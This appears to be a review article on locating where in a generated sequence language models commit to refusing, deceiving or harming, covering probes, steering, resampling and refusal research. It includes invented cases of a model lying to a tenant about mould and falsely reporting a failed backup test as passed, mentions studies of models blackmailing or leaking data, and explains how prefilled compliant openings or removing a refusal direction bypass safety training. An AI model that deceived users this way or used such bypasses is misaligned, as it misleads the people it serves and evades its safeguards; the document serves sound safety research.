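# Where in a Generated Sequence Language Models Decide to Refuse, Deceive or Cause Harm

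## What does it mean for a model to decide something at a token?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its reply may refuse a dangerous request or help with it, tell a user the truth or a lie, or lay out a plan that would hurt someone. Each of these is a property of the whole reply, but the model produces the reply over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and at some point the outcome becomes settled. A growing body of research tries to find out where. In this research, "decide" is loose shorthand for at least four measurable things, which can happen at different places in the same text. It need not mean that a model deliberates as a person does.

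### How a transformer writes text

Most current language models are transformers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give a plain account of how these work. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position alone. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

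state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state is the vector at one position and one layer. Researchers also call it the residual-stream activation because it is a running sum that every layer adds to, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the newest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

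The draw is the only random step in this process. The same text gives the same probabilities, apart from small numerical noise, so two continuations of the same text diverge only where the draws differ.

Later positions learn about earlier ones through attention. At each layer the model computes three further vectors from the hidden state at a position: a query, a key and a value. The key works like an index entry and the value holds the content. To process position t, an attention head (one of many such units in a layer) multiplies the query at t with the key at each position t′ up to and including t, and turns the products into weights that sum to one:

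weight(t, t′) = softmax over t′ of (query at t · key at t′ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vector. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the hidden state at t. Nothing flows backwards, since a position cannot read one that comes after it. The software keeps all keys and values in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it need not compute them again for every new token. The traffic is heavy. In Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links feeding the prediction at token 101 (8 heads, 80 layers and 100 earlier positions), each of them carrying 128 numbers.

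The cache can therefore carry a lot of information that the text does not show. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) altered the MLP output at layer 29 once, just before the model gave a numerical answer, and then removed the alteration. The model wrote the same first digit, a 1, whichever way it was pushed, but its probabilities for the next token differed. The push had changed the stored keys and values in layers 30 to 35 at that one position, and replacing those entries with the ones from the opposite push reproduced the opposite run's next-token probabilities exactly. In ordinary generation, without such an intervention, the text determines the cache, so the same text always comes with the same stored state.

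### Prompt, chain of thought, answer

An ordinary chat model begins its reply immediately after the prompt. A reasoning model first generates a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning enclosed by special marker tokens, and then the answer. It generates both token by token.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) argues that a chat model without reasoning has to choose between refusing and complying at the boundary between prompt and reply, since its first tokens already read "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". This is a little too strong, because a model can open with "Sure" and refuse a sentence later. A reasoning model could make the choice where the prompt ends and the chain of thought begins, anywhere inside the chain of thought, or where the answer begins.

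### Four senses of "decided"

Suppose a model will end up lying. The lie is *readable* at a position if a simple classifier can predict it from the hidden state there. It is *settled* if resampling (generating many continuations of the text so far) nearly always yields a lie. It is *steerable* if an intervention on the hidden state at that position changes whether the model lies. It is *stated* once it appears in the text.

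An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows how these can differ. A model acts as a letting agent. Its prompt includes a file that records mould in the bedroom last winter, and a prospective tenant asks whether the flat has ever had damp. The model writes five sentences of reasoning and then answers. In the table below, the probe column gives the classifier's accuracy over many similar conversations. The steering column gives how often the model lies after a researcher pushes its hidden states towards honesty during that row's sentence alone, keeps the sentence's wording, and then lets the model continue.

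| Text so far ends with | Probe accuracy | Lies in 100 continuations | Lies in 100 after steering this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She is asking about damp." | 50% | 50 | 48 |
| "The owner wants a tenant by Friday." | 70% | 70 | 66 |
| "The file mentions mould last winter." | 71% | 72 | 15 |
| "The bedroom has fresh paint now." | 96% | 98 | 95 |
| "A short, friendly reply is best." | 97% | 98 | 97 |
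| Answer: "No, there has never been any damp." | 100% | 100 | – |

The lie becomes readable at the second sentence, where the classifier starts to predict it better than chance. It is steerable almost only at the third, where the model addresses the awkward fact, and it is settled at the fourth. The model states the lie only in its answer, and no sentence in the chain of thought announces that it will lie.

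If a classifier predicts the final outcome from new partial texts with 95% accuracy, those texts had mostly settled the outcome. When 70 of 100 continuations from a text end in a lie, no classifier reading that text can predict the outcome of an individual continuation correctly more than about 70% of the time, because the outcome still depends on tokens that have not been sampled. Low accuracy does not show that the outcome was still open, since a weak classifier can miss an outcome that resampling shows to be certain. High accuracy can also mislead if the classifier has picked up something other than the final outcome, which is a real danger.

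### Probes

Researchers call such a classifier a probe. The simplest kind multiplies the hidden state by learned weights and adds a constant. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as a few thousand states from replies that turned out honest or dishonest. To check whether the probe has found something real, they often train a second one on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first one's. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it, and they recommend using probes to generate hypotheses that an intervention can then test.

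A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning, on runs where it later got the answer right. A probe trained to predict the upcoming name was correct 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. A probe of the same kind, trained on the same states to predict the final answer, was correct 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. If the upcoming name had also been the final answer, an experimenter could easily have mistaken the first result for evidence of a decision. With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, and a probe that reads the whole preceding text, the final answer was easier to predict than the upcoming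 name. The experiments differed in model, task, positions and probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

A probe's position in the text also affects what its results can show. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that a probe at the end of a chain of thought may pick up information copied from the written explanation, in which case its agreement with the explanation is weak evidence about what came before. A probe placed earlier can detect an answer before the text reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's answers to easy questions from its hidden states well before a second model could predict them from the text alone.

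### Patching

Patching tests whether part of a model's internal state causes its output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from the first run into the second, and measures whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. The copied part may be a hidden state at one layer and position, a single direction within it, or stored keys and values.

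Han and colleagues tried this on their puzzles in a test they call exploratory. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its layer-20 state with the state from before a mention of another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. This test suggests that the state at those positions controlled the next word and very little else.

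Tokens at other positions affect more of the text that follows. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, then had each original model generate text using the fine-tuned model's stored keys and values. Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless prompts mostly transferred, while skills such as parsing sentences into a formal structure mostly did not. A harmful disposition transferred in part. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned replies 7.2% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, compared with 0% for the original model and 4.8% for the original using the fine-tuned cache at every position. The effect was concentrated at a few positions, including the fixed template tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. For dispositions like misalignment, including or leaving out the last token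 of the prompt made a substantial difference by itself. A position with no meaning of its own can evidently hold much of what shapes the reply, at least after this kind of light fine-tuning.

### Steering

Steering adds a fixed direction to hidden states while the model writes. The usual recipe for the direction is a difference of averages: the mean hidden state over examples with the wanted behaviour, minus the mean over examples without it. Most methods add it at every generated token. To steer only at selected positions, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, put a switch into the formula:

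new state = old state + gate × strength × direction

The gate is 1 at positions that receive the push and 0 elsewhere. The strength sets the size of the push, and a negative value pushes away from the behaviour. The selection rule sets the gate, though papers often call the rule itself a gate. The rule's budget is the share of positions it may steer. If two rules use the same direction, strength and budget, they differ only in which tokens they choose. The simplest rule selects each token at random with a fixed probability, and is the baseline that any more sophisticated rule has to beat.

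Steering earlier positions still affects a position whose own gate is 0. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes how a change spreads upwards through the remaining layers and forwards into later tokens, which read the altered keys and values. This is why steering only a few positions can work, and why the effects of steering many can compound.

Detecting a behaviour with a probe does not guarantee being able to steer it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe could detect these failures, but 29 steering set-ups did essentially nothing to correct them. The probe was only 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, so this result alone is weak evidence. But the same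 code did steer refusals, and Liu attributes the failure to the steering direction mostly overlapping with directions that the model needs for answering correctly. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) points to a different and more fixable problem, which is that ordinary probes partly rely on directions that predict a concept but have little downstream effect. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

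Steering can also work when the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state directly into token probabilities, fails to read out the right answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports this in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model. In three others, the logit lens read out the right answer but steering failed. A trained probe might have found the answer in the 10 cases where the logit lens did not.

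### Why the position matters

Steering lowers text quality. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues found that repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model) rose steadily with the share of tokens they steered. In a later paper, they suggest this happens because many tokens already fit the wanted behaviour, so steering them gains little and still moves the hidden state away from those that occurred in training. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that an instruction in the prompt is more selective, shifting the hidden states strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others. If most of the effect comes from a small set of positions, a method that finds them could keep the benefit and leave the other positions unsteered. Such a method might use the model's uncertainty about the next token or attribution scores,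 which are meant to show how much each token contributed to an output.

Timing also matters for monitors, because many safety filters judge a finished reply, while chat services show text to the user as the model writes it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) notes that the harm may be done as soon as one unsafe token appears. Filtering the prompt is early enough, but it doesn't measure whether the reply will be harmful, and a model may well refuse a harmful prompt. *ForeSight* (2026) therefore tries to estimate the harmfulness of the whole reply from the hidden states right after the first generated token. Reading hidden states as the model runs can also add little delay. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) increased average response time on Qwen3-8B by 2.34%.

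How late a monitor can act depends on its purpose. One that only has to block a reply can wait until just before the user sees the harmful part. One meant to redirect the model must act earlier. Zur and colleagues (2025), whom Liu cites, found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even while its hidden states still show uncertainty. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) see the practical benefit in detecting a commitment to deceive as it forms. A system could then rewrite only the sentence that commits the model to deceiving and let the model continue, instead of discarding the whole chain of thought, as it would have to today.

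## How can the point of decision be measured?

Resampling measures whether the text so far has determined the outcome. A researcher fixes a prefix (all the text up to some position), has the model write many continuations from it, and scores each finished reply, for example as a lie or not. The share of lies estimates how likely a lie is, given that prefix. The researcher then lengthens the prefix by a token or a sentence and repeats the process. Plotting the estimates against prefix length gives a commitment profile. A commitment point is a position where the profile jumps by more than a stated threshold.

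In an invented example, a model looks after a company's servers, and a manager asks whether last night's backup passed its test. The log shows that the test never finished. In one run the model reasons for five sentences and then reports a pass. A researcher samples 100 continuations from each of six prefixes of that run:

| Prefix ends with | Share of lies | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 0.12 | – |
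| "He is asking about the backup test." | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| "The log stops halfway through." | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| "A pass would let him close the ticket today." | 0.62 | +0.47 |
| "Two lines should be enough." | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| "I'll confirm that it went fine." | 0.93 | +0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the sentence about closing the ticket is the only commitment point, yet 38 of 100 continuations from there are still honest. The lie is close to certain after the last sentence, but that sentence raises its probability by slightly less than the threshold.

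A jump like this happens when the model samples one of the sentences it could write next. Before it writes the sentence about the ticket, the rate is 0.15, which must equal the average of the rates after each possible next sentence, weighted by the sentences' probabilities. If sentences with a combined probability of one fifth lead to a rate of 0.62, the rest must average about 0.03. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, state the general rule that the true probability of the final outcome is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.

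If a run ended in a lie, its profile must rise from its starting rate to 1 by the end, so only the shape of the rise is informative. The profile cannot jump at a sentence that the model was certain to write, even if the outcome depends heavily on that sentence. If the profile is already near 1 at the end of the prompt, resampling cannot locate the decision more precisely, and researchers have to look inside the model, for instance with a probe on the prompt's hidden states.

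### How many continuations are enough?

Each continuation either ends in a lie or doesn't, so the count of lies behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is

standard error of one rate = √( p(1 − p) / n )

This is largest at p = 0.5, where 50 continuations give √(0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.071. A jump is the difference between two such rates. The two sets of continuations are independent, so their variances add:

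standard error of a jump = √( 0.071² + 0.071² ) ≈ 0.10

When the true rate is 0.5, 10 continuations give a standard error of 0.158 for a single measured rate and 0.22 for the difference between two. A measured jump of 0.3 is thus three standard errors with 50 continuations but only about 1.3 with 10. In a 60-sentence chain of thought whose true rate stays at 0.5, chance alone would produce three or four upward jumps of more than 0.3 with 10 continuations per prefix. With 50, it would produce one in about every 19 such chains.

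Merrill and Srivastava used this reasoning to choose 50 continuations and a threshold of 0.3. To check the choice, they sampled 100 continuations at every sentence of 100 short deceptive runs, then drew smaller sets from each 100 continuations. Where the full set had a jump of at least 0.3, sets of 10 located it to within one sentence in 74% of cases, sets of 25 in 88% and sets of 50 in 94%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because those 50 are half of the 100 used as the standard.

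Estimates near 0 or 1 are less noisy than those in the middle, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for this. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a variable threshold in *Cliff Tokens*. They looked for tokens at which a model's chance of solving a maths problem drops, using 64 continuations per token, and counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. This requires a drop of 0.18 where the later rate is 0, and about 0.24 in the middle of the range.

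Larger samples give much smoother profiles. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 continuations per position on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 per position on two of them. The disagreement between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of continuations per position. With larger samples, the profiles were flat or drifted slowly at nearly every position and changed sharply at a few. Most of the variation in a profile built from few samples is therefore noise, not evidence that the model is sensitive to every token.

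### Forking tokens

An overlapping team (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) studied sharp changes of this kind in an earlier paper, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They resampled GPT-3.5 at every token, including from tokens it could have written but did not. They first generated a base path by having the model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they listed up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They appended each of these to the base path up to that position and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracted the final answers.

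Each candidate token w at position t thus has its own distribution over final answers, o(t, w). Weighting these by the probability of each token gives the outcome distribution for the position:

o(t) = Σ over w of p(w | text before t) × o(t, w)

This is a commitment profile with more than two possible outcomes. To find abrupt changes in it, the team reduced o(t) to one number per position, its distance from the distribution at the start. They then fitted a Bayesian change-point model, which cuts the curve into straight segments and estimates the probability of each number of cuts and where the cuts fall. They counted a path as having a change point if at least one cut was more than nine times as probable as no cuts.

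The change-point model covers only the path that GPT-3.5 took. A survival analysis covers the turnings it passed. At each position, the hazard h(t) is the total probability of the alternative tokens whose answer distribution lies further than a set distance from that of the base token. The chance of reaching position t without drawing any such token is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

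The paper prints survival as one minus the product of the hazards, rather than the product of one minus each hazard. This looks like a slip, since the printed quantity would rise towards 1 while the plotted curves fall. Small hazards accumulate quickly, so a hazard of 1.5% per token gives a survival of 22% after 100 tokens.

The share of answers with a change point ranged from none on puzzles about flipped coins to 63% on joining the last letters of names. It was 43% on MMLU (an exam-style benchmark), 27% on school maths problems and 7% on short stories. Average survival at the end of an answer was low on every task, between 0.13 and 0.33. It was only 0.20 on the coin puzzles, even though they had no change points, and the two measures were essentially uncorrelated across all answers. An answer with no change point can still have many places where a different token would have led to a different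 outcome.

Some forking tokens are unsurprising. Asked about an American actress born on 19 June 1972, GPT-3.5 was most likely to give the right answer, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where it wrote "Mia". From there nearly all continuations ended in Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Other forking tokens look innocuous. In one maths problem, an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" led mostly to $3,528, while the word "by" in the same place led mostly to $504. The correct answer was 21. The correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point was weak and, if anything, positive, so forking tokens were not just improbable words sampled by bad luck. On the letter-joining task, many outcomes stayed open until the model wrote the answer itself.

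The evidence comes from about 30 questions per task and one model that is now several years old. The scorer, Gemini Flash, also sometimes counted two wordings of the same answer as different answers, which is a problem for measuring any open-ended outcome.

### Forcing an answer or letting the model continue

Reasoning models write far longer texts than GPT-3.5 did, so researchers usually resample their output by sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of measuring how much a sentence matters to the final answer. It uses one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each of ten maths problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves between 25% and 75% of the time.

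Forced-answer importance cuts the model off. After each sentence, they appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and sampled 100 answers. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answer distributions before and after it:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ over answers a of P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) )

This is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

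Counterfactual importance lets the model go on reasoning. One set of 100 continuations starts after sentence S. Another starts just before it, so that the model writes some replacement T. Often T says the same thing as S, in which case the comparison reveals nothing about S. The team therefore turned the sentences into vectors with an embedding model, which places similar meanings close together, and kept only continuations in which the cosine similarity of S and T was below 0.8, the median:

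importance of S = KL( answers after a T that differs from S ‖ answers after S )

Forced answers shift most at calculations, whereas counterfactual importance is highest for sentences that make a plan or express doubt, because a plan often determines the calculations that follow it. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In sentence 13 (counting from zero), it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the resampled success rate rose steeply. An answer forced at that point was still always wrong, since the model had not yet done the conversion.

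A forced answer can also be wrong when the model would have reached the right answer by continuing. Zhou and colleagues took 90 chains of thought that had already reached the right answer and inserted a false correction ("Wait, I made an error earlier", followed by a wrong number). Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32% of the time. When the model continued reasoning, it ended with the right answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The answer a model gives when stopped is a poor guide to its final answer.

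Many studies use forced answers anyway because they take little compute. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the model's answer probabilities after each step and found that most chains switch abruptly from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines commitment as the earliest tested prefix after which the forced action never changes. This definition at least requires the preference to last, but researchers can apply it only to a finished run.

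The filter in *Thought Anchors* can leave few replacements if the model nearly always writes S or something like it, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten. A model may also write the removed idea a few sentences later, so some later studies resample repeatedly until the idea no longer appears.

### Can attention replace resampling?

*Thought Anchors* also tests two measures that use the model's internals. The one that needs less compute uses only attention weights. For each attention head, the team averaged the attention that a sentence receives from all sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which the team call receiver heads, concentrate this attention on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's score is the attention it gets from the most concentrated of these heads. Sentences that express planning, doubt or checking score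 highest, and calculations score low.

There is modest evidence that receiver heads contribute to performance. Disabling the 512 most concentrated of the model's 1,920 heads cut its accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 others from the same layers cut it to 37%. When the team disabled only 256 heads, the difference was small: accuracy was 49% without the most concentrated heads and 53% without the others.

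For the other measure, the team masked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and recorded how much the model's predicted probabilities changed at each later token. Masking is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effects, while resampling also captures indirect ones, such as when one sentence leads to a second that leads to a third.

How far do the three agree? For this comparison, the team used a version of resampling that measures effects on later sentences: how much more often a given later sentence, or a close paraphrase, appears when S is present than when something different replaces it. The average rank correlations were:

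| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Masking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Masking and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver-head attention and masking | 0.19 |

Bogdan and colleagues call the two correlations between masking and resampling substantial, given that the measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. They call the correlation between receiver-head attention and resampling weak to moderate. Masking and attention each correlate positively with resampling in at least 18 of the 20 chains of thought, so the agreement is probably real. But a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Using attention to choose which sentences to resample would miss many that matter. Position also distorts the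 attention scores, because a late sentence competes with more preceding text for attention. Masking has a different problem, which is that it puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Cost, and shortcuts that miss things

The chains in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If continuations are about as long as the text they replace, sampling 100 continuations at every sentence of one such chain requires about 30 million tokens, and sampling 100 at every token requires nearly 900 million. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours on 1,610 answers, or about 2.5 per answer, even though they stopped early on hopeless ones.

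Binary search can reduce the number of positions that need testing. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method that splits a solution in two and keeps splitting any segment whose success rate differs between its ends, until it isolates single pivotal tokens. Merrill and Srivastava use a related search for deception. The Phi-4 report notes that the method finds every pivotal token only if the success rate moves almost entirely in one direction. Success rates often move in both directions. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found erratic changes, with stretches of reasoning that made success less likely. In one chain that Ko and colleagues examined, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait". Of the 358 answers in which they found at least one such drop, 32% were still correct.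 A search that compares only the two ends of a segment can therefore miss a fall and recovery inside it, and even a large change may later be reversed.

*Forking Fast* instead takes fewer samples at each position and smooths the estimates by pooling neighbouring ones, except across detected forks. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, smoothing improved the estimates as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples. At the largest forks, however, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Spacing the sampled positions further apart is riskier than smoothing, since sampling only every 16th token largely missed the forks.

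### Choices that move the commitment point

Where a jump appears depends partly on how the researcher splits the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* splits it at blank lines and after full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, then merges fragments of fewer than ten characters with a neighbour. If three short sentences each raise the chance of a lie by 0.15, none passes a threshold of 0.3, but the same words joined by commas would count as one sentence with a jump of 0.45.

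A profile also depends on the model's sampling settings. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the model always produces the most probable token, so all continuations of a prefix are the same and every estimate is 0 or 1. Merrill and Srivastava tried 18 settings on one model. Between the least varied and the most varied setting, the average similarity between alternative next sentences fell from about 0.75 to 0.44. They did not measure whether the settings changed where the jumps occurred. Their main text gives the temperature as 0.7 but their appendix gives 0.5, which makes the absolute rates harder to interpret.

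Researchers often test a sentence's effect by writing it themselves and inserting it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared this with sampling until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. In scenarios where models tend to blackmail someone or leak information, handwritten sentences discouraging this had effects near zero, as did sentences copied from other runs. Sentences the model produced itself at that point had much larger effects. Models often ignored the inserted sentences or soon overrode them. Zhou and colleagues also inserted their false correction, so a doubt the model had raised itself might have done more damage.

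Some profiles have no single commitment point because the outcome changes gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then added each chain to a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 continuations after each addition. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole chain. The hint had slightly biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. The stories in *Forking Paths* also often shifted gradually from one ending to the other. A threshold of 0.3 would detect no commitment point in such a text, even though the outcome changes as much overall as in a text with one sharp jump.

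## Where is refusal decided?

Researchers have studied refusal with nearly all the methods described so far. A chat model that answers immediately has mostly settled whether to refuse by the end of the prompt, but in a model that reasons first, the outcome can stay open well into the chain of thought.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, will often answer a harmful request with harmful content. Developers then train it to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked which part of the reply this training changes. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer that another model had written. They gave the same text to a base model and to its safety-trained version, and compared the two models' predictions at each token:

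gap at token k = KL( trained model's prediction ‖ base model's prediction ), given the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the gap was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

The training had mostly taught these models to open with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Such an opening is enough to make even a base model look safe. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time with no required opening, but only 2.1% of the time when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". With four other refusal openings, the rate was between 5.4% and 16.4%. Conversely, when a reply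 already began by complying, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content in more than half of cases.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training changes little beyond the opening of a reply. First, people who write example replies almost never write one that starts to comply and then refuses. Second, reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a partly harmful reply for the training to penalise.

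Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a third. After the first words of a refusal, a base model can already predict much of the rest, which leaves the training little to correct. Their argument concerns the softmax function, which turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, a small change in its raw score changes that probability at the rate

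rate of change = p(1 − p)

This rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training uses such rates to adjust the model, so it barely changes a prediction that is already almost certain. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that if the base model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is smaller than a constant times √(2ε).

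Real models meet this condition only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues count values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and the rate above is largest at 0.5. The average may hide many tokens that are nearly certain. A weaker condition would also explain the result. If the base model already continues refusals with about the right probabilities, the corrections from different training examples mostly cancel, even when individual tokens are uncertain. Base models behave very safely after a refusal opening, which suggests that something like this is true.

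Newer training methods can spread the change over more of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model write an assessment of the request before a token that states its decision. The difference between the model's safety-trained and untrained versions lasts through the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then disappears. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that the difference from the base model stays high throughout the reply on harmful prompts and low on ordinary ones. The finding that the change is only a few tokens deep therefore applies to a common way of training models and may not hold for others.

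### Do the first tokens settle the outcome?

Qi and colleagues measured where two models differ, not where one model's outcome becomes settled. Their result therefore does not show that a chat model decides to refuse at its first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer to none of the 330 instructions when nobody interfered with its reply, so its commitment profile must have been close to its final value at the end of the prompt, before the first token. If a model refuses a request 97 times in 100, writing "I cannot" can raise the probability of refusal by at most 0.03.

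For such requests, the prompt almost fixes the outcome before the model writes its first tokens, which then reveal it. Forcing a different opening changes the outcome, so the model can be steered at these positions. But this provides little evidence about ordinary replies, because the model would rarely produce that opening on its own.

The first token matters more when the model gives real probability to both kinds of opening. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran seven chat models on 2,650 prompts, first always taking the most probable token and then sampling at temperature 2.0, which is far more random than usual. Of the prompts a model refused at first, it still gave a coherent refusal to 91.9% on average at temperature 2.0, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9%. Some of the other replies were incoherent. For between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts first refused, at least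 one in ten samples was a coherent reply that did not refuse.

That work is meant to keep refusals reliable at high temperature. In one version of the method, a probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the model would refuse if it always chose its most probable token. When the probe is confident, the software can skip a slower check. The probe can be right about that reply and still be wrong about a sampled one, because it doesn't account for the randomness of sampling. The hidden state at the end of the prompt therefore helps predict whether the model will refuse, but doesn't fully determine it.

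A refusal opening can also come to nothing. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied a harmless kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question it cannot answer instead of making something up. A probe on the hidden state before the first token could tell upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. It beat the best classifier that saw only features of the question by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, so it was picking up more than the question's date or topic. (On Llama 3.2 3B the margin was too small to trust.)

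Kazei then pushed the hidden state towards refusal once, just before the first token. Qwen3-1.7B opened every reply with a refusal, but only about a third of the replies ended as refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden state led to the same proportion of completed refusals, so the push seems to have affected only the opening. Gemma completed 87% of its refusals after a very strong push and 30% to 40% after weaker ones.

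This looks like the opposite of Qi and colleagues' finding that a few words were enough to keep a base model safe. The wording probably explains some of the difference. Most of the openings in Kazei's experiment began with "As", which is easier to follow with an answer than "I apologize, but I cannot". The models are also very small, and refusing because they don't know a fact is different from refusing a harmful request. Still, a method that counts refusals by their first words would have scored the push as a complete success.

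### Harm and refusal at the end of the prompt

If the prompt mostly determines whether the model refuses, the next place to look is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, where a few template tokens separate the instruction from the reply.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied these tokens in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each template token and each layer, they took the mean hidden state over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the mean over 128 harmless ones. Each difference was a candidate direction. For each model, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts and called it the refusal direction.

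Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with many requests that they normally refuse. A single direction thus strongly controls refusal, at least in these models.

However, the experiment does not show where the model decides to refuse. Arditi and colleagues read the direction at the template tokens but intervened at every position, so the effect could have come from any of them. They also derived the direction by comparing harmful with harmless instructions. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the direction could represent either harm or refusal.

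Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The hidden states of these prompts grouped by whether the instruction was harmful when measured at the last token of the instruction, and by whether the model was going to refuse when measured at the last template token. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

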